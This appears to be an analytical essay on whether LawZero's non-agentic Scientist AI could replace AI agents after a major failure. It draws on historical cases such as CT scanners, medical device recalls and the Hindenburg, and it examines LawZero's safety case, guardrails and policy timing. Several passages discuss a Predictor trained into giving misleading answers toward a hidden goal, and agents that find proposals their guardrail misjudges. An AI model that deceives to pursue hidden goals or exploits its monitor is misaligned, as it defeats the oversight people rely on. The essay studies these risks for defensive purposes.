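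Many of the new features were simple patches, such as dose displays and alerts for unusually high settings. But manufacturers also returned to a method they had shelved in the 1970s. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, which can produce a usable picture with up to 90% less radiation. Early computers needed about 45 minutes for each slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even after 2009, the new images looked artificial, and radiologists needed retraining to read them. Just over half of the CT systems introduced after 2010 offered iterative reconstruction.

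This was a large technical change, but hospitals were still buying CT scanners, so it counts as a patch by the definitions used for reactors and aircraft. It resembles the passive safety systems that manufacturers later built into light-water reactors. Patents and product applications for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, which avoid this kind of radiation, rose much less, by about 10%, and the increase was statistically significant only for patents.

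Use of high-radiation scans also fell by about 20% relative to other imaging among older Americans on Medicare, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. The biggest manufacturers benefited most, with safety patents rising 280% at the top five companies and 110% at smaller ones. Galasso and Luo attribute the new technology mainly to demand, since regulators had asked only for the simpler fixes and Congress never passed the bill it was considering. Customers who will pay for safety can therefore change a product without a legal deadline, and here they mostly paid the incumbents for a safer version of the same machine.

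Recalls seem to help a company's rivals. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) examined medical device recalls in the United States from 2003 to 2015 and measured how long each company took to submit its next product to regulators. It separated 16,456 incremental products, which resembled devices already on sale, from 191 major innovations. For incremental products, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's own recalls was associated with submitting 75 days later, while the same increase in its competitors' recalls was associated with submitting 42 days sooner.

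For major innovations, the overall effects were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Recalls of closely related products appeared to have very large effects, including a delay of about four years for a company with many more recalls than usual, but 191 products are too few for that figure to be reliable. The size of the effects on ordinary products is also uncertain. The early version estimated that one recall delayed a company's next submission for the same product by 197 days. A later version, summarized in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Product recalls and new product development*, estimates a delay of up to 43 days. It also finds that only publicly traded rivals and those with a broad range of products sped up.

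The direction of the effect is more consistent, and it looks like what happened with robotaxis. In 2005 Guidant recalled several implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, and it did not submit another new model for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, quickly submitted new defibrillators. Waymo similarly expanded while Cruise was recovering. In both cases, customers could move to another supplier without giving up the technology.

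Lawsuits also slow defendants' introduction of new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of the type in dispute. Submissions recovered afterward, and devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. One reason for the delay is that a plaintiff may be able to use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Liability can thus encourage safer products in the long run while giving a company a reason to delay replacing a design just after an accident.

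Across these studies, a failure usually leads to a safer version of the same product or more business for a rival selling something similar. Medical devices may be a special case, however, because regulators approve incremental products more easily than new ones.

### The Hindenburg

The passenger airship is the best-known example of a technology that disappeared after a disaster, though the disaster probably brought forward its end by a few years. The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, and 36 people died. No airship ever carried paying passengers across the Atlantic again, and airplanes took over the route. Airplanes were already overtaking airships before the fire. In 1936, American airlines started flying the DC-3, and Pan American was carrying passengers across the Pacific in flying boats. Pan American opened a transatlantic service in 1939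 that took about a day, whereas an airship needed two or three. An obvious fix, replacing the hydrogen with helium, which does not burn, was unavailable because the United States controlled nearly all of the world's supply and would not sell it to Nazi Germany. Even without the fire, the Second World War would have interrupted passenger airship service.

The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, considers a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible" because commercial pressure pushes companies to release promising tools before testing them properly. He may well be right about the risk of an accident, but airships were already losing passengers to a faster competitor, whereas by December 2026 no non-agentic system was drawing customers away from AI agents.

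## What a non-agentic AI would need to have ready before a failure

The tanker and CFC cases suggest that a substitute needs a supplier who can deliver it by a believable date, and that customers need a reason to switch. The developer of a non-agentic AI would therefore need a working system that does useful jobs, a safety argument outsiders can check, and enough money, computing power and staff. The system would also need to fit into the way people work, and governments would need tests and draft rules that favor it. In December 2026, Scientist AI had a published safety argument and a large government commitment, but its developer, LawZero, had no product to sell.

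### A working system

A system would be ready if customers could run it on real problems and get answers good enough to act on. LawZero's Scientist AI had not reached that stage by late November 2026, when the organization's *Research* page listed papers but no released system.

In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that LawZero planned two demonstrations. In the first, it would train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a large existing model with the new method. This would produce a more capable system at much lower cost, but Bengio said it would lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

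The guarantee therefore does not cover the version most likely to be ready after a failure. Bengio thinks that version would probably be fine, and he hopes to show that deception falls as this extra training continues. That might satisfy a company looking for a better monitor, but a regulator who had heard that the guarantee was the reason to prefer this design would be harder to convince.

### Performance on the jobs people give to agents

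A fair test would measure the system together with the person using it. Suppose an agent repairs the online shop's payment program overnight and needs 10 minutes of the engineer's time, while the same repair takes her three hours with Scientist AI. If her time costs $60 an hour, the repair with Scientist AI costs $170 more. That is worth paying if the agent has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $170,000 of damage. These numbers are invented, and a buyer would need real ones for each job. Scientist AI would do best on jobs where the answer is most of what the buyer needs, such as forecasting or choosing which experiment to run.

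Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. It would break its reasoning into statements that it can evaluate separately, and learning what causes what should help it in unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that companies had not seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to consider a different method. LawZero published the mathematics in July, so of these two explanations, only the competition between companies still applies.

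Even a head-to-head comparison could mislead. LawZero found that most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little more training on anything. Bengio suspects their developers had prepared them too closely for those tests. If a model's score falls after LawZero converts it, the drop may therefore reflect lost test preparation rather than lost ability. Testers would need new problems that neither model could have seen.

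### What the safety case proves

LawZero's safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), addresses the risk that training accidentally produces a Predictor that gives misleading answers to achieve a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues first choose a harm to prevent. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after a guardrail has screened them, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers.

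The argument has four steps:

1. Training aims at one target, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a fixed set of data and a neutral starting point. The target has no stake in what people do with its answers.
2. The authors sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the target overall. Before training, some share of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. Call the largest such share *R*.
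3. Training might increase the dangerous share within a band. Call the most it can multiply that share *C*.
4. The chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor, at any stage, is then at most *C* × *R*.

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, Scientist AI is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 previously healthy users. The guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

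The paper describes this number as only illustrative and says that its theorem does not assume independence. But the assumption matters a great deal, because a Predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors made this error, the dangerous share would be 1%. The paper acknowledges that the protection could collapse if harmful patterns of error are common among Predictors that score equally well.

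They expect *C* to be small because LawZero's training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after someone receives its answer. Training would therefore favor dangerous Predictors only by accident, if at all. But they assume a limit on *C* and do not prove one. Given that limit, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. They say that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

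Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who reject the limit on *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the honest target and become as safe as that target. The result still requires the target to be safe over a whole period of use, because a guardrail could approve a thousand answers that each add an acceptable risk but together create an unacceptable one.

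### What the safety case leaves to experiment

The case does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. Leaving out honest mistakes could matter a lot after an accident, because regulators have to deal with those too, as they did when a Cruise car with no hidden goal dragged a pedestrian.

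Some of the assumptions can be tested. The paper states what separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. Researchers could ask a trained Predictor whether someone made a claim and whether the claim is true, then check whether its answers stay consistent when the questions are paraphrased or translated. The paper suggests examining how the Explainer accounts for the data, to see whether it relies on facts about the world or only on what people have said.

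Researchers could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar overall accuracy. If they found many, *R* would be too large and the safety case would fail, but *R* could still be too large even if they found none, because they would have examined only a tiny fraction of the possible Predictors.

Outsiders can already check the algebra, which is more than most AI developers offer. To check whether the assumptions hold, they would need trained models and access to the training process. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the training, but making a guardrail withhold more answers makes it safer and less useful.

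### Money, computing power and staff

To be ready, LawZero would need to be able to train a competitive model or have a partner that could. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specializes in predicting harm. A version that acts as an agent would need about as much as the leading models, which he said his "little nonprofit" could not afford.

On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding for LawZero at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) described the commitment as up to C$300 million. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reports that the money will pay for a larger international research team and high-capacity computing. LawZero will put part of the computing infrastructure in Canada, in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, and plans to open an office in Berlin.

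The incidents of 2026 probably helped LawZero make its case to governments, but they did not start governments' interest in its work. In February, Canada and Germany named that work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic reported that month that Ottawa would back the organization. In April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, Bengio said he was negotiating with several governments and expected hundreds of millions "pretty soon".

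LawZero's press release announcing the money, reprinted by Thailand Business News, cites "recent incidents" as evidence of the risks from AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, instead emphasized that the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). This fits Kingdon's account well, since the proposal and its supporters were in place before the event that made it look urgent. The attack may have increased the amount or brought the announcement forward, but the public timeline doesn't show whether it did.

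At an assumed exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$216 million, or six times the roughly US$35 million that LawZero had raised from philanthropy by April. Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending on computing infrastructure and training at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the total is only $200 billion, the C$300 million commitment is about 0.1% of it.

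Bengio said that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. If a full-scale model cost US$2 billion, the new money would cover about a tenth of it. LawZero can therefore afford a proof of concept, but somebody else would have to pay for the product that replaces agents.

### Fitting into existing work

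A substitute would be ready in this respect if customers could adopt it without changing much else, as with the double hull. Scientist AI comes closest to this when used as a guardrail, because companies already use monitors and could add another without rebuilding their agents. The main cost is computing, and Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would double the bill, which Bengio called roughly right.

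False alarms could cost more than the computing. Suppose the shop's agent takes 50 actions to finish a repair and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. The chance of finishing without an interruption is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so about four repairs in ten would stop and wait for a person. The guardrail also needs a safe default when it blocks an action. Doing nothing is usually safe in an online shop, but it may not be in a hospital, and Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need separate analysis.

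To replace agents, Scientist AI would need software that lets people act quickly on its answers. The software might show a shop's engineer a proposed fix, the chance that the fix would break refunds, and a button to install it. If installing a fix is that easy, she may think less before doing it, and if she approves every fix, the shop effectively has an agent.

### Tests that tell the two designs apart

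A law that favored non-agentic AI would need a test that gives the same result when different inspectors apply it to the same product. For part of the test, inspectors would check who chooses each step in the deployed system, whether software carries out the model's outputs automatically, and whether the people who approve actions ever reject one.

Another part would concern training, because a model that only answers questions could still have learned to steer its users. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders would find it hard to certify from a model's behavior that its developer had followed LawZero's training rule. Inspectors would need the developer's training code, data and records of how it chose the final version. For example, a developer might train three versions without rewarding them for their effects, then release the one whose advice customers followed most often. Nothing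 in the training itself would look wrong, but the developer would have selected a model for its influence on people. The safety case explicitly rules out this kind of selection. Its requirements could be the basis of a standard, but the inspection procedure still has to be written.

### Draft rules and sponsors

A rule would be ready if a legislator could introduce it the week after a failure. It would specify which jobs it covers, when it takes effect, who certifies the systems and what exceptions apply. Bengio has outlined a treaty in which countries would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate one another, but these are principles and not yet a draft. None of the bills that members of Congress promoted after the Hugging Face attack would provide such a rule.

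Canada and Germany would be natural sponsors, since they already pay for the research. They could start by requiring their own ministries, from a set date, to use a certified non-agentic system for forecasts and research advice, and to explain in writing any decision to use an agent instead. This would not replace most agents, but it would give LawZero or a partner a first customer, which the developers of the PIUS reactor never found.

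### A timing example

A substitute benefits from a failure if it is ready before the policy window closes. A pause can extend that window. A phase-out date helps more, because legislators then need only a believable promise of a substitute when they vote, and suppliers have until that date to deliver it.

The example uses these assumptions:

- **The failure** happens on January 1, 2027. This date is invented.
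- **The window** stays open for 17 months, the time between the Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act. This is generous, because double hulls had been in service for years before the spill.
- **A convincing demonstration** of Scientist AI arrives between April 2027 and April 2028. In April 2026, Bengio said LawZero needed to speed up its engineering "in the coming year or two". He did not promise a delivery date, so this is a hopeful reading.
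- **A commercial substitute** follows two years after the demonstration, between April 2029 and April 2030. The two years are invented.
- **A phase-out law** takes effect 40 months after it passes, about as long as the tanker law gave shipyards before every new tanker delivered for US waters needed a double hull.

| What happens after the failure | Last useful date | Demonstration | Commercial substitute |
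|---|---|---|---|
| The window closes after six weeks, about as long as Congress took to pass the Patriot Act | Mid-February 2027 | 2 to 14 months late | 26 to 38 months late |
| The window lasts 17 months | June 2028 | 2 to 14 months early | 10 to 22 months late |
| A six-week pause extends the 17-month window | Mid-July 2028 | 3 to 15 months early | 9 to 21 months late |
| Legislators pass a phase-out law in month 17 | June 2028 for the vote, October 2031 for the product | 2 to 14 months before the vote | 18 to 30 months early |

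A full-scale non-agentic AI would be ready in time only if there were a law phasing out agents. A six-week pause, the length of the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026, would make almost no difference. The demonstration matters more than its small size suggests, because without it legislators would have little reason to believe a promise of the full-scale version. They would also need to know who would build that version, and LawZero, unlike DuPont, would need a large company or several governments to say they would do it.

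A procurement rule could also give suppliers more time. If government contracts last three years, about a third come up for renewal each year, so a supplier that missed the 2028 renewals could still compete in 2029 if the rule were still in force.

A later failure would also improve the odds. If it happened in January 2030, the same 17-month window would last until June 2031, and the commercial substitute would be ready even without a phase-out law. But companies would have spent three more years building their work around agents, so there would be more to replace.

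Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replied that nobody can be sure, but that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe justifies the attempt. He also wants a plan that gives partial protection early, with stronger guarantees if there is more time. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not rebut the prediction that customers will already be committed to something else.

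### Goals, experiments and wrapping

Some critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. The model could propose this without a hidden goal, since building an agent might be the most promising route. A guardrail could withhold the plan if it predicted enough harm, but people who wanted the cure might well build the agent anyway.

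Predictions can also change what they predict. If voters trust an AI's election forecasts, naming either candidate might help that candidate win, so a forecast for either one could come true. In LawZero's design, the model estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and separate code applies a rule to choose among the answers. People can inspect the rule, but whoever writes it gains some influence over the election.

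The same critic argues that a system that cannot experiment will fall behind, because observation alone often cannot show what causes what. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together in summer, but someone who saw only those two figures could not tell that hot weather explains the pattern. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of experiments that people and other agents have run, and can suggest new ones for people to run. This answers the objection in principle, but a laboratory whose AI runs thousands of experiments overnight would probably learn faster.

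LawZero's guarantees also do not prevent someone from wrapping the Predictor in software that carries out its suggestions. Only control over who can use the model, or a rule about deployed systems, could prevent that.

### Lost labor and rival countries

People who gave up agents would lose the work agents do for them, even if the replacement were safer. They would lose little in jobs where they mainly want advice, but a lot in jobs such as programming, where they want the work done for them. A non-agentic substitute is therefore much more likely to replace agents for some uses than for all of them.

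The loss would be more serious between rivals. An army whose AI aims and fires by itself would be faster than one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim, even if both systems understood the battlefield equally well. A business that asks an AI for advice could likewise fall behind a competitor staffed by AI agents. A country that gave up agents while its rivals kept them might lose out both militarily and economically.

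Bengio replies that countries should act together, through a coalition, at first mainly of democracies, that develops AI jointly and verifies that its members keep their promises. The Montreal Protocol gives some support for this, because its trade restrictions made staying outside costly. But a country that kept its agents might gain a military advantage, which would be a much greater temptation to cheat than the cheap refrigerators a country gained by continuing to make CFCs. Inspectors would also find software harder to track than chemicals.

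Countries without a leading AI company have less to lose by supporting non-agentic AI. This may help explain why Canada and Germany are funding it and the United States is not.

### The guardrail as a patch

LawZero plans to offer the guardrail first. Bengio thinks companies are much more likely to adopt an addition to their current systems than a replacement that demands money and attention. In LawZero's July announcement, Iulian Serban, its head of research and development, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". If a serious failure happened in 2028, the guardrail might be the only finished product LawZero had to offer.

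It would also suit the companies whose agents had failed. They could buy the guardrail, announce that the best-known critic of agents had designed it, and keep selling the same product. Officials could reasonably conclude that they had dealt with the problem, and LawZero would then have helped to end its own opportunity to replace agents.

This would be a good outcome if the guardrail made agents safe, but Bengio himself doubts that it would be enough. An agent trained separately from its guardrail might discover proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find wordings that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The most capable agents, which worry him most, would be the best at finding such proposals.

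A large fall in total incidents could hide how little a guardrail does to prevent severe ones. To use invented numbers, suppose agents cause 100 harmful incidents a year, 90 minor and 10 severe. A guardrail that stops 90% of the minor incidents and 20% of the severe ones would leave nine minor and eight severe. A company could truthfully advertise an 83% reduction in incidents, and a buyer who looked only at that figure could miss that people were nearly as exposed to severe incidents as before.

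As Bengio argues, a guardrail gives developers time to build the more ambitious version, but it also gives time to the incumbents, who have far more money to spend. A guardrail could still help a replacement if it gave LawZero income, records of how its predictions perform and customers who trust them. But if it missed a well-publicized attack, people might hold that against the whole approach, as utilities held the bearing problems at Fort St. Vrain against gas-cooled reactors.

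A law could reduce the conflict by treating guardrails as temporary. Like the Oil Pollution Act, it might pair an immediate measure with a deadline, requiring guardrails at once and setting a date after which the riskiest jobs would need a design that met a stricter standard. Legislators would have to include that date at the start, while people were still alarmed.

### If the predictor becomes an agent

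By 2026 Bengio no longer presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. He told Wiblin that he could have explained the idea better, and that the next step after the guardrail was an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. In this method, the Predictor first estimates how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. Software can then choose an action that scores well on both.

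LawZero would train the agent and the guardrail as parts of one neural network to stop the agent from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes. The network would estimate how reliable its own answers were, and training would keep the agent from relying on actions whose harm estimates were uncertain. The shop's agent might then repair the payment program overnight but leave the customer records alone, because the harm estimate for deleting duplicates was uncertain.

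This would remove the biggest commercial objection, since customers would keep the labor that agents provide. It would also change what "displacement" means. The shop would still have an AI agent, so by the definitions used for the other cases, the agentic design would have survived. But the current way of training agents, which rewards them for results, would disappear. The nearest comparison is the double hull, which changed how shipyards built tankers but not what tankers were used for.

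A company could make this change without its customers noticing, much as it replaces one model with another today. That would make the change easier to adopt but harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether a person chooses each step, but two agents that do the same work may look identical from outside even if only one was trained safely. People who had just watched an AI agent cause a disaster might also be reluctant to accept a different kind of agent as the remedy.

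The safety case does not yet cover agents built on the Predictor, leaving their safety to future work, and LawZero describes such agents as a subject of current research. If a failure happened in the next year or two, supporters of Scientist AI could therefore offer either a guardrail that leaves today's agents in place or a promise to build a safer agent.
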